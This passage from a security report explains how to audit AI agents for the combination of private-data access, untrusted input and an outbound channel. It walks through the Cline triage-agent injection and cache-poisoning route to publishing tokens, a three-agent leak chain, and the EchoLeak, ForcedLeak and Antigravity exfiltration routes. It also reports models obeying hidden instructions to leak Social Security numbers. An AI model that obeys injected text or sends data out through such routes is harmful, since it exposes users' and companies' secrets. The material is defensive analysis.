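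mcp-audit finds nothing because the agent uses only built-in tools. Now suppose the shop removes the built-in web access and adds an MCP server that fetches pages, listed in a fourth file, `.mcp.json`. In settings-only mode, mcp-audit would list the server and might infer network access from its name or command. A connected scan could confirm that the server opens any address. Neither scan would report the full combination, because `cat` and the secrets file lie outside the MCP settings.

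An OpenClaw agent with the same abilities gets different results. If only the owner can message it and it uses a large model, none of the joined checks in the catalogue seems to apply. Running it on a model with 8 billion parameters and without a sandbox would trigger the critical warning about small models. xrails would report the secrets file in the agent's workspace and the missing sandbox as two separate problems.

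### What the settings do not show

For a remote server, the settings usually contain little more than an address and perhaps a credential. The server's operator can change what a tool does without changing the address, so a scan that reads only the settings would miss the change. mcp-audit can save tool descriptions and compare them on a later connection, which catches some changes. For local programs, it can also check whether the file on disk has changed. It can't observe what a remote server does with the data it receives.

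Built-in tools cause a different problem, because a settings file often lists only departures from the defaults. In an earlier version of OpenClaw, the agent could fetch web pages unless the owner had turned this off, even if the file had no web setting. A linter therefore has to know the defaults for every version it covers. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, an unchanged settings file could start to produce different behaviour.

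The saved files also may not record permissions that users grant by approving an action for the rest of a session or starting the agent with an option that bypasses approval. OpenClaw's audit has a similar limitation with passwords. If the owner supplies the gateway's password only at startup, the audit can't find it in the settings, so the owner has to enter it again for the audit to check whether another part of the system reuses it.

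A running agent may not match its settings files even if nobody has granted it new permissions. GitLab's security advisory database describes a flaw in which OpenClaw could fail to detect that certain sandbox settings had been reordered, and keep running the agent in an old container (an isolated environment) that no longer matched the file. OpenClaw's audit now looks for some outdated containers used for browsing, which requires checking the computer as well as the configuration.

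When several agents run on one machine, an auditor also needs to know which settings belong to which agent. OpenClaw's audit reports when agents on the same gateway can reach each other's sessions without restriction. It raises this finding from informational to a warning when the settings suggest that the owner trusts some agents more than others, for instance because one runs in a sandbox.

Agents from different vendors are harder to assess. Claude Code and OpenClaw could pass hostile text through a shared folder, like the two agents in the earlier example, but neither OpenClaw's catalogue nor xrails' list of rules includes a check for this. Pooling both agents' settings would not fix the gap, because a scanner might then report a combination that the agents could not form, alone or together. The auditor has to establish which permissions each agent has and what the agents can pass to each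 other.

### How little independent testing there is

A fair comparison would run several scanners on the same configurations, which people had already checked for the three conditions, and report false alarms, misses and how often the scanners agreed. There is little published evidence of this kind.

AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, compared three MCP scanners, running them together on ten remote servers and two repositories. According to the review, Cisco's scanner looks for suspicious patterns in tool descriptions, mcp-scan looks for changes in configuration, and mcp-audit examines configuration, suppliers and login requirements. The reviewer recommends using all three because each checks something the others miss.

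If the scanners look for different things, disagreement between them is a poor measure of accuracy. One may report a misspelled package name while another reports a suspicious description, and both may be right. Twelve cases are also too few to estimate an error rate reliably. A scanner that judged 12 independent cases correctly could still be wrong about up to 22% of similar cases, at the 95% confidence level.

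The makers' evidence mostly shows that their programs work on examples they prepared. xrails has 312 automated tests and sample files that should or should not trigger its rules, but the project description gives no precision or recall for real repositories. The developer of saagpatel's mcp-audit asks users for redacted reports to help calibrate the scanner. AppSec Santa's *mcp-audit* reviews the other program with that name and shows it giving a demonstration configuration 0 out of 100. Testing a configuration full of obvious faults can show that a scanner detects them, but not how many ordinary combinations it misses.

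Users therefore have to rely largely on the makers' own claims about how accurate these scanners are. Outside testing can produce very different results, as it did for Cisco's scanner in offline mode. Before relying on a scanner, an organisation can test it on a few pairs of configurations that differ in one respect, such as whether the agent may open any web address or only the company's own site. The scanner should report the combination in the first configuration and clear the second.

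## The Cline issue-triage agent and its release credentials

Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, used an agent to sort the issues filed on its GitHub project. The agent's settings gave it no access to the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. In February 2026, someone used one of those credentials to release an unauthorised version, and they probably got the credential through the agent.

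### Agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that test a project's code, package it and publish it. On GitHub, maintainers define these jobs in workflow files kept with the code. Each workflow starts in response to an event, such as a new issue, a proposed code change or a set time of day. GitHub then runs the workflow's steps on a temporary computer. A step may run a command or use a ready-made component called an action. Anthropic's claude-code-action, for example, runs Claude Code as one step of a workflow.

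Some steps need passwords or keys. Maintainers store these as pipeline secrets, and a workflow receives a secret only if its file refers to it by name. GitHub also gives each run a temporary token for working with the repository, and the file can limit the token's permissions.

Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* counts more than 12,000 public workflows that use claude-code-action. By default, only people or programs with write access to the repository can start the agent. Maintainers can relax this restriction, and they have a reason to if they want the agent to answer strangers' issues.

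### From the first report to the unauthorised release

On 21 December 2025 Cline added a workflow in which Claude Opus 4.5 analysed each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The agent had a shell, file-editing tools and web access, and the workflow copied the issue's title straight into its prompt.

Security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger later that month. He writes in *Clinejection*, published under the name adnanthekhan, that the agent followed the instructions in a hostile issue title in every test he ran on a copy of the repository. He reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried three more times by 7 February but received only a ticket number.

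Khan published his findings on 9 February. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. One of these was a token for npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. Khan passed this on, and on 11 February Cline told him it had revoked all the old tokens. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only functional change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate program. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked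 the right token. Rizwan reports that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody took user data.

Neither account proves that the thief got in through an issue title, though Khan calls that the most obvious path. He also found that Cline's nightly release workflows had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February, leaving traces that match a public attack tool he had written. Cline explains how the theft could have worked but doesn't identify the issue or the person responsible.

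### Where Cline kept the release credentials

Cline stored its publishing tokens as pipeline secrets. Two scheduled workflows used them to publish nightly test versions to npm, OpenVSX and Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace. The triage workflow requested none of these tokens. It had a key for Anthropic's API and a temporary GitHub token that could read the code and edit issues but not change the code.

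The workflows shared a cache, a store of downloaded files that saves later runs from fetching them again. On GitHub, every workflow that runs on a project's main branch can read and write the same cache. The nightly extension workflow restored its dependencies, the outside code that Cline relies on, from this cache. An attacker who controlled the triage agent's shell could put altered dependencies in the cache. When the nightly workflow restored them, the attacker's code would run in a job with access to the publishing tokens.

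GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage workflow had no permission to delete one. But in November 2025 GitHub began removing old entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeded 10 GB. An attacker could therefore fill the cache until GitHub removed the genuine entries, then add altered ones under the same names.

The nightly tokens could also be used to publish production releases. The two extension registries tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but anyone with a nightly token could skip that step by publishing directly to the registry.

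### The audit at three scopes

The result of an audit here depends heavily on the unit of audit:

| Scope | Sensitive access | Untrusted input | Outbound reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage workflow | An API key and a limited GitHub token | Issues from anyone | Shell, web access and issue comments |
| Whole repository | Also the publishing tokens, in the nightly workflows | Still visible only in the triage workflow | Also the publication of nightly versions |
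| Repository, shared cache and registry accounts | The same tokens, now known to permit production releases | Also reaches the nightly workflow, through the cache | Also the publication of production versions to all users |

The triage workflow alone meets all three conditions, so the basic rule flags it. The finding looks modest, though, because the only stored secret at risk is the agent's own API key, which a thief could use to run up a bill but not to publish software. An auditor who disregarded that key might conclude that the workflow had no sensitive access.

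An auditor working at the repository scope can see the publishing tokens. Pooling the workflows would flag the project, along with almost any other project that has a triage agent and publishes software. A more careful auditor would look for a path between the triage workflow and the nightly one. The two ran separately and had no declared connection, so the auditor might well decide that the agent could not reach the tokens.

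The nightly workflow's file contains a clue, a step that restores the cache. Willison (2026) describes this workflow and the triage workflow as sharing a cache key, the name under which GitHub stores an entry. But Khan and Rizwan both point out that a workflow can write to the cache without a caching step of its own, so finding no such step in the triage workflow's file could give false reassurance.

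An auditor can see that an outsider might release software as Cline only by using the widest scope. A more resistant model in the triage workflow might have stopped the attack at the start, but the nightly workflow has no language model that could refuse the code it restores from the cache. The stricter count for an agent's saved notes also applies to caches. If outsiders can influence any workflow that writes to a cache, the auditor should treat whatever other workflows restore from it as untrusted.

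### What checkers for workflow files now flag

Several static checkers would now flag Cline's triage workflow. sisakulint's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* looks for the setting that lets any GitHub user start an agent. Its *AI Action Excessive Tools Rule* flags an agent with a shell or file-writing tools in a workflow that outsiders can trigger, and its *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule* flags issue titles and similar text placed in a prompt. The first two cite the Cline attack as the danger they address. The security firm Trail of Bits offers a skill that guides an agent through a similar review. Khan notes that the security company Aikido had published the same pattern of misconfiguration before the theft.

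The connection to the release workflow is harder to detect. sisakulint's *Cache Poisoning Rule* looks for a workflow that combines caching with code from a proposed change, which is not what happened at Cline. zizmor's *Audit Rules* describes a more relevant check, which flags caches in workflows that publish software. Its description concentrates on releases started by a release event or a version tag, though, and Cline's nightly workflow ran on a schedule. The two triggers that zizmor classes as dangerous don't include new issues, and its *Release Notes* list no rule specifically for agents in versions 1.19 to 1.29. A project might need both tools, and someone would still have to connect their findings.

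The best published count comes from *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which ran a static checker called TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows in 10,792 repositories. TaintAWI traces text from outsiders through a workflow and reports when it reaches either the prompt of an agent that has tools or a model whose answer a later step uses to change something, for example by adding a label to an issue. The checker clears a workflow if a guard, such as a list of permitted users, keeps outsiders from starting it. An instruction telling the model to ignore injections doesn't count as a guard.

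TaintAWI found a path for outside text in 881 workflows. Guards protected 362 of them, and TaintAWI reported the other 519. The researchers reviewed these manually and judged 496 exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. The 496 were in 440 repositories.

Only 103 of the confirmed cases involved an agent with tools, as at Cline. In the other 393, the model just returned text and a later step acted on it. These workflows can still be dangerous, but they don't contain an agent in the sense used here. The researchers also didn't test for the three conditions, since they counted a workflow as vulnerable if an outsider could change a label. Some of the workflows may also be inactive. Of the 343 previously unreported cases, the researchers prioritized 187 in repositories with GitHub stars or a successful workflow run. Maintainers had responded in 26 cases and accepted or fixed 24.

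The count could also be too low, because the collection included only 5,212 workflows that use claude-code-action, less than half of Wiz's figure.

Wang and colleagues ran four other checkers on the same workflows, and each found between 66 and 78 of the 496 cases. These totals understate how well the checkers spot agents like Cline's, because none could follow a model's answer into later steps. They found between 64% and 76% of the 103 cases with an agent. TaintAWI found all 496 cases only because the list came from its own reports. When the researchers reviewed 400 alerts that only the other checkers had raised, they found 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed.

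CodeQL, GitHub's code analyser, was one of the four, and it found these cases only after the researchers had specified which inputs were prompts. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announces a new check for prompt injection, but the changes it lists for workflow files concern runner labels and the wording of an alert.

TaintAWI would probably have flagged Cline's triage workflow, because the issue title went straight into the agent's prompt. It would not have traced the attack to the publishing tokens, since the researchers left cache poisoning out of scope.

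One recommended fix may also hide untrusted input from a checker. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. sisakulint correctly treats the number as trusted, but the agent still reads the same hostile text when it fetches the issue. An auditor should therefore count untrusted input as present, even though the restricted command may limit what an attacker can do.

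A dynamic check can show whether an attack works in a real pipeline. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) creates temporary repositories and runs actual agent workflows in them, so GitHub's own limits on credentials and permissions apply. It tested eleven attack scenarios on five workflows from four AI providers.

Attackers target these agents, though such attacks seem rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments for text that people can't see but agents can read. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that maintainers used for triage, review or automated builds. In July 2026, for example, someone hid instructions in a bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project for its triage agent to expose the workflow's GitHub token.

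When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them. None worked after they removed hidden comments from the text. Removing comments would not have helped Cline, because the attack was in the issue title, which is visible. The search would have missed a hostile title for the same reason, so its count of 43 is a minimum.

### Cline's repairs

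Cline's repairs affect different conditions:

| Repair | Effect |
|---|---|
| Removed the AI triage workflows | Removes untrusted input, since strangers' issues no longer reach an agent with a shell |
| Stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials | Removes untrusted input from the release workflows, by closing the route through the cache |
| Replaced the publishing credentials | Makes stolen copies useless but removes none of the three conditions |
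| Replaced the stored npm token with proof of identity from GitHub at each release | Reduces sensitive access, since there is no lasting npm token to steal |
| Will limit any future automation to read-only work without a shell | Reduces outbound reach, but issues would still be untrusted input |

Either of the first two repairs would have broken the chain Khan described. The second is useful even for a project that keeps its triage agent, and OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends it for all release workflows. This repair makes releases somewhat slower because each run has to download its dependencies again.

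Under the new npm arrangement, the release workflow can still publish, so malicious code that got into it by another route could also publish while the workflow ran. Each npm release now carries a signed record of the workflow run and source code that produced it. This record would have exposed version 2.3.0, which someone published from outside Cline's pipeline. It would be less useful against an attack inside the pipeline, because the altered release would come from a genuine run.

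Khan also advised Cline to publish nightly versions under a separate identity, so that a stolen nightly token could not affect production. Cline's published list of fixes does not include this, and its move away from stored tokens covers only npm.

An audit of the registry accounts could have missed the exposed token. After the failed replacement on 9 February, Cline checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked. Cline now requires staff to test the old credential directly before treating it as revoked.

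## A permission filter that forbids the combination

The audits described so far look for the three conditions after an owner has set up an agent. An organisation can also apply the rule earlier, when a program decides which permissions to give an agent for a particular task. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes such a filter. Companies usually give an agent every credential its job might require, so an agent that is only summarising a document can still make web requests. An attacker can't misuse a credential the agent doesn't have, so Noyan's filter withholds whatever the task doesn't need.

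### Three checks on each permission

The filter starts with a role ceiling, a fixed list of the permissions a department's agents may ever hold. For example, engineering agents may read the company database, but legal agents may not. Next, a classifier reads the user's request and predicts which permissions the task needs. If an engineer asks for a summary of a page on the company wiki, the agent may read only the wiki, although the ceiling allows twelve other tools. Finally, fixed rules remove dangerous combinations from the remaining permissions.

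The classifier is separate from the agent, so the agent can't obtain more access by inventing a reason for it. The filter also requires higher confidence from the classifier before granting a risky permission, such as reading the database. But the classifier is itself a language model, and an attacker who gets text into the task description may be able to make it approve every permission under the ceiling. The fixed rules would still apply, because they don't depend on the text of the request.

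Another weakness is that the classifier sees only the initial request. An agent investigating a fault may read a ticket and then discover that it needs to read and run code. The filter must either interrupt the work or grant those permissions from the start, in case the agent needs them. A company can measure this disruption beforehand by running the filter in observe-only mode, in which the agent keeps all its permissions while the system records every tool call the filter would have blocked.

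### The synthetic company and its 600 tasks

Noyan has not yet tested the filter. The paper's main result is a dataset for training the classifier, based on TechCorp, an invented software company with six departments. A language model wrote 600 tasks that TechCorp's employees might give an agent, ranging from 60 for legal to 150 for engineering. In a separate step, a model labelled each task with the fewest permissions it needs, chosen from a list of 15. The model that wrote the tasks did not have this list, so it could not tailor the tasks to the labels.

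One human reviewer labelled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's answers, which gave 688 decisions to compare. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters and is related to the measure used in the tool census, was 0.917. The reviewer then read the model's reasons in the 20 disagreements and judged the model's label right in ten, their own label right in eight, and two unclear. With these corrections, kappa rose to 0.967. The first figure is safer because the second relies on the reviewer settling disagreements with their own earlier work.

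Judged against the corrected labels, the model missed 4.4% of the permissions that tasks needed and wrongly granted 0.2% of the others. These errors add up, so the full set of permissions was right for only 85% of tasks. The figures measure the quality of the training data. They don't measure the accuracy of the classifier, which Noyan has not yet trained, or show whether the filter stops attacks.

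The paper also reports a 93% fall in "ceiling violations", cases where a task needed a permission that its department could not have. The number fell from 46 to three after Noyan revised the company's policy and generated the data again. The exercise was useful for finding gaps in a policy, but the fall does not mean that agents ended up with less access, because three of the five revisions raised the ceilings. Engineers, analysts and security staff gained permission to read email, which brings in untrusted input, and analysts also gained permission to make web requests.

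### Why the rule forbids a pair

Under TechCorp's policy, an agent that can read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. If the first two checks approve such a combination, the filter keeps the database permission and removes the outbound one. Let P be the set of permissions that pass the first two checks. Then

granted = P − {external email, web requests}, if P includes database reading

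granted = P, otherwise

Suppose an analyst asks for a report that combines sales figures from the database with current exchange rates from the web. The classifier approves database reading, web requests and file export, and the filter then removes web requests. The agent can export the sales figures but can't look up the rates. Noyan raised the analysts' ceiling so they could add live outside data to reports, so the rule removes a permission that the policy had granted for this purpose. The labels don't account for the forbidden combinations, so counting the tasks that need both permissions would show how often the rule disrupts ordinary work, but the paper does not report that count.

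Noyan's rule forbids combining sensitive access with outbound reach (A ∧ O), while the flagging rule also requires untrusted input (A ∧ U ∧ O). The two rules are equivalent if untrusted input is always present, so forbidding the pair amounts to assuming that it is.

This assumption holds for web requests, because the pages an agent fetches are untrusted input. For email, it can block harmless work. The filter would stop an agent that reads only figures entered by the company's own staff and emails invoices to customers, even though that agent meets only two of the three conditions. Still, the assumption is often correct, because customer databases tend to contain text that customers typed, as in the Supabase attack. Proving that no outsider's text can reach an agent requires checking every source it reads.

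The rule also lets some dangerous combinations through. Noyan claims that rules of this kind make the three conditions structurally impossible to combine, but both forbidden pairs the paper names involve the database. An agent that can read email and send it externally, like Meta's Email-Bot, meets all three conditions, and neither pair applies to it. By a rough count, eight of TechCorp's 15 permissions give access to private data and at least three (external email, web requests and running code) can send it out. Covering them all would take 8 × 3 = 24 forbidden pairs, and would stop an agent from reading a customer's email and answering it.

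### The agent that has to look up a vulnerability

To show why such rules are needed, Noyan describes a hypothetical agent that manages security flaws. A user asks it to search the internet for a flaw in Keras, a machine-learning library, and check whether the company's training pipeline uses the affected software. The agent may be able to read the company's model weights, the files that make up a trained AI model, and could upload them to an attacker. A rule that denies internet access to any agent with access to the weights would prevent the theft. Noyan doesn't mention that the rule would also prevent the search, which the company needs to find out whether it is exposed.

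The company could avoid this choice, because the task doesn't require the weights. The agent only has to know which libraries the pipeline uses, so permission to read only that list would leave an attacker little to steal. Alternatively, an ordinary program could download published vulnerability records every day, and the agent could search the copy without going online.

A similar problem arises when an agent reads a database and sends the result to another internal system through a web request. Noyan acknowledges that the filter would block this unless its rules distinguish internal addresses from public ones. Many companies would probably be tempted to use one agent to search the web and another to read private data instead. Each agent would pass the filter, but together they could still leak data.

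### A leak through three agents

Suppose a company has three agents, and its web tool opens only a fixed list of pages, so that an agent can't hide data in a web address:

| Agent | Permissions | Condition its permissions meet |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent | reads web pages, writes tickets | untrusted input |
| Support agent | reads tickets and the customer database, writes reports | sensitive access |
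| Mail agent | reads reports, sends external email | outbound reach |

The filter would approve all three agents. But an attacker who can edit one of the web pages could plant an instruction that the research agent copies into a ticket. The support agent reads the ticket, follows the instruction and puts customer records into a report, along with the attacker's address. The mail agent then sends the report to that address. A rule that forbids any agent from having two of the conditions would catch the earlier example of two agents with a shared folder, since one of them could both read private files and send email. It would miss this chain because no agent has more than one of the conditions.

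In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar leak with real models. A central agent passed work to a database agent and a mail agent. The database had a public table and a private one, which held employees' Social Security numbers and was open only to authorised users. The researchers hid an instruction in the public table's column of department names. When an authorised user asked a harmless question, the database agent could read the instruction, collect the private numbers and tell the central agent to have them emailed out.

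They ran each of five models 3,000 times, and four leaked the numbers at least once. GPT-4.1-mini leaked them about once in every four to nine queries, depending on the test, o4-mini leaked them once in all its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Another version had no mail agent, and the instruction was to copy the numbers into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally did so, which suggests that its resistance to leaking data by email doesn't extend to other outbound channels.

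The researchers also combined models, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the central agent and GPT-4.1-mini in the other roles. Data leaked about once in every six to 16 queries. The weaker model had reworded the hostile instruction in a way that disguised its purpose, so the stronger one did not recognise it. Newer models may resist better than these 2025 ones, but a company can't assume that one strong model will protect the whole chain.

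*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks between agents, reports that current frameworks can screen what enters and leaves a system but cannot restrict the messages its agents send each other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a related danger, in which one agent passes its authority to the next without reducing it. One remedy is a digital token that grants less authority at each step and records where that authority came from. Reducing authority would not by itself stop the three-agent leak, because each agent already has few permissions and the attack uses only those.

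### How far an agent reaches through others

The simplest way to audit a group of agents is to pool their permissions. *Safety is Non-Compositional* proves that, in its model, a group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain a minimal dangerous set. Here that set is the three conditions, so an auditor who pooled the three agents' permissions would find the leak. But pooling assumes that the agents can combine everything they have, so it would also flag three agents in separate departments that never exchange anything.

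Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, a paper from July 2026, counts only the agents that one agent can influence. The method draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U can write to something that V reads. An agent's reach is its own actions plus those of every agent it can get to by following the arrows:

E(U) = the union of A(V) over U itself and every agent V reachable from U

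Here A(V) stands for the actions V can take directly. In the example, one arrow runs from the research agent to the support agent through the tickets, and another runs from the support agent to the mail agent through the reports. The research agent's reach therefore includes all three agents' actions, the support agent's includes its own and the mail agent's, and the mail agent's includes only its own. An auditor who applies the flagging rule to each agent's reach will flag the research agent, where the hostile text enters.

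Links through a shared resource run in one direction, but Parisel treats direct communication between agents as two-way, even when it looks one-way. For example, if the support agent sends the research agent a question, the answer may contain text from a hostile web page, so the research agent can also influence the support agent. An auditor who drew an arrow only from the support agent to the research agent would miss the attacker's route to the customer database.

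This caution can produce false alarms. If the three agents sent each other direct messages instead of sharing tickets and reports, each would reach the other two and the auditor would flag all three. It would flag the mail agent even if that agent returned only a delivery receipt. Parisel acknowledges that the model doesn't yet account for filters or other protections on a channel.

The method also leaves out links that seem to have little impact. It measures the distance between two resources by their places in the company's structure:

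distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. A resource's distance from itself is zero. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering belong to the same division at depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between their resources is 1.75 × 2⁻³ = 0.21875, which is also the example's threshold. Two agents that share a resource get an arrow only if the distance between some resource the first can write and some resource the second can read is at least the threshold.

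This is a problem for an auditor looking for data theft. The support agent writes only reports and the mail agent reads only reports, so the distance between them is zero. Any threshold above zero removes the arrow between them, and the auditor misses the leak. The formula does not account for what the mail agent can send. An auditor checking for the three conditions should set the threshold to zero, which keeps every arrow.

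The framework also covers agents that approve access for others. In one of Parisel's cases, an agent writes the evidence that a second agent reviews before deciding whether to release something to the first. The first agent can't approve its own access, but it can influence the agent that does. An auditor who looked only at direct permissions could easily miss this influence.

The only evidence for the framework is an example of an invented company with ten agents. None of the agents communicate directly, so the example doesn't test the two-way rule. Parisel presents each finding as a reason to review a configuration, and leaves it to future work to measure how many of the flagged routes are real problems.

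### Tracing a finding backward and forward

After an incident, an investigator needs to know which route the attacker used. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM for this purpose. (BOM stands for "bill of materials", a list of the parts in a product.) One layer of the graph contains lasting parts such as models, tools, skills and stored memories, and the other contains the events of a run, including inputs, goals, decisions and tool calls. Links show, for example, that an agent wrote something to memory or sent a message to another agent. Labels record details such as whether a source is trusted and whether the user confirmed an action. Agent-BOM records what the agents did, whereas Snyk's flow graph covers the tool sequences an agent might follow.

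An audit has four steps, which in the three-agent example would work as follows:

1. The auditor picks a suspicious starting point, such as the mail agent's message to an unknown address.
2. Tracing backward, the auditor follows the links from the email to the report, the ticket and finally the hostile web page.
3. Tracing forward, the auditor checks whether the email was delivered and whether the instruction also reached other agents or a stored memory.
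4. The auditor compares the whole path with a rule, which might require an untrusted source, an action that resulted from it and a real effect.

Tracing forward also helps with the clean-up, since a copy of the instruction left in memory could cause another leak. In one of the researchers' scenarios, a malicious agent told a second agent to send emails without asking for confirmation. The second agent stored this as a user preference, and when a user later asked it to send an email, it did so without confirmation. An auditor who examined only the later session would see an ordinary request, but the graph links the missing confirmation to the stored preference and then to the malicious agent.

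Li and colleagues built the system as an OpenClaw plugin and ran it with GPT-5 on four scenarios based on attacks from earlier research. This is stronger evidence than Parisel's worked example, because the software ran on a real agent and reconstructed all four attacks. But only one scenario involved sending private data to an outsider, through a fake weather skill that read sensitive files. The researchers also knew what each attack was, so reconstructing it was easier than finding an unknown one. They don't report a detection rate for other attacks or a false-alarm rate for ordinary work.

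The graph also depends on logs of what each agent read and which messages passed between agents. Without them, the path will have gaps. An investigator could try to fill the gaps by searching for the attacker's words, but that would fail if an agent had rephrased the instruction, as GPT-4.1-mini did in the tests by Naik and colleagues.

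## Outbound routes that the settings did not show

Noyan's filter cuts off outbound reach by withholding permission to send email or make web requests. This works only if those permissions cover every way data can leave. In 2025 security researchers extracted data from three products through routes that an auditor reading a list of tools could easily have missed.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

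Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using its user's emails and files, so it has sensitive access. It also has untrusted input, because anyone can email the user. Copilot could not send email on its own, so an auditor who looked only for sending tools might have missed its outbound reach and passed it.

Aim Security, a company that studies attacks on AI products, found an outbound route in Copilot in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports. The attacker emails an employee, who later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the email's instructions make it add an image to its answer, with private data written into the image's address. The employee's chat window loads images automatically, so displaying the answer sends the data, even though the model only wrote text and called no sending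 tool.

Microsoft had three defences against this:

- A classifier looked for prompt injections. It missed this one because the attacker had worded it as a business request to a human reader.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but not an alternative one.
- A content security policy, which tells a browser where a page may load content from, blocked images from unknown sites. But it permitted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives, so the attacker could route the image request through Teams.

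The attack is called "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link, but they do have to ask Copilot something that brings the email into its input. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft reported that nobody had used the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the alternative kind of link from outside content, which narrows the route out. They also write that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep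 outside messages away from Copilot, which reduces untrusted input but makes the assistant less useful.

### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Companies use Salesforce Agentforce to build agents that work with customer records, and many also have a Salesforce form on their website for visitors' enquiries. On 28 July 2025 the security company Noma reported that an attacker could put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent would also look up other customers' details and put them into an image address (The Hacker News, 2025).

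Salesforce's content security policy permitted only approved sites, so it should have stopped the image from loading. But one approved domain had expired and was on sale for as little as $5. Willison recounts that Noma's researchers registered it and received customer data in their server logs. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, Noma said the theft "would have been impossible" without this gap.

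The settings did not show the problem. The domain's name suggested that it belonged to Salesforce, and the entry had been correct when someone added it. An auditor would have had to look up who owned the domain, and to repeat the check regularly, because a registration can lapse without any change to the settings.

Salesforce recovered the domain and corrected its policy. From 8 September 2025, it also required an administrator to approve every external address that an agent generates or calls, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. The approval requirement makes a leak harder even if the browser's policy has another gap. However, each customer must now maintain its own list of approved addresses, and the domains on that list can also expire.

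### The Google Antigravity leak

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, published on 25 November 2025, explains how the cloud-service keys left Google's coding tool in the attack described earlier. The agent wrote the keys into a web address and told a second agent, which controls Antigravity's built-in browser, to open it.

Google had limited the browser to a list of permitted sites (an allowlist), but the default list included a public service for logging web requests. Anyone can create an address on the service and read whatever is sent to it. Developers use such services to test their software, which may be why Google had included it. The service was working as its operator intended.

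In this case the settings did contain the evidence. The attack worked only with the browser tools on, and the user could read the allowlist. But an auditor would have missed the problem by checking only that an allowlist existed, or by reading it without knowing what the service did.

Turning off the browser would not have been enough, because PromptArmor found three more leaks that did not use it. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, by Johann Rehberger, describes leaks through a tool for reading web pages and images in the chat. Rehberger had reported the same weaknesses in May 2025 to the makers of Windsurf, the editor on which Google based Antigravity.

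PromptArmor did not report its findings to Google before publishing them, because Google already warned users about data theft. Willison (2025) noted at the time that Google listed the problem as a known issue and was working on a fix. The image route was still open in June 2026, when Odson and Morris (2026) used it to take a planted key in *Faking the Pipeline*. Antigravity asked the user for approval first, but it showed the agent's harmless-sounding description of the step without the command or the destination, so even an attentive user could not have known what the agent was about to do.

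| Flaw | What the settings suggested | Route out | Found by | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No tool for sending email, and images only from approved sites | An automatically loaded image, through a permitted Teams service | Aim Security | Microsoft fixed its servers in May 2025 |
| ForcedLeak | Images only from approved sites | An image from an approved domain that had expired | Noma | Salesforce recovered the domain and now requires approval of addresses |
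| Antigravity leak | Browser limited to listed sites | A listed site where anyone can log requests | PromptArmor | Google was working on fixes, but an image leak still worked in June 2026 |

### Why a list of sending tools is a lower bound

Outbound reach includes any effect that an outsider can observe, and some of these effects come from programs that the agent does not control. The flagging rule from the opening section looks for all three conditions in S, the agent's set of tools. EchoLeak shows that the search for outbound reach has to go further. Let D be the programs that display, store or forward what the agent writes. The audit should flag the agent when

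∃ a, u ∈ S, o ∈ S ∪ D : A(a) ∧ U(u) ∧ O(o)

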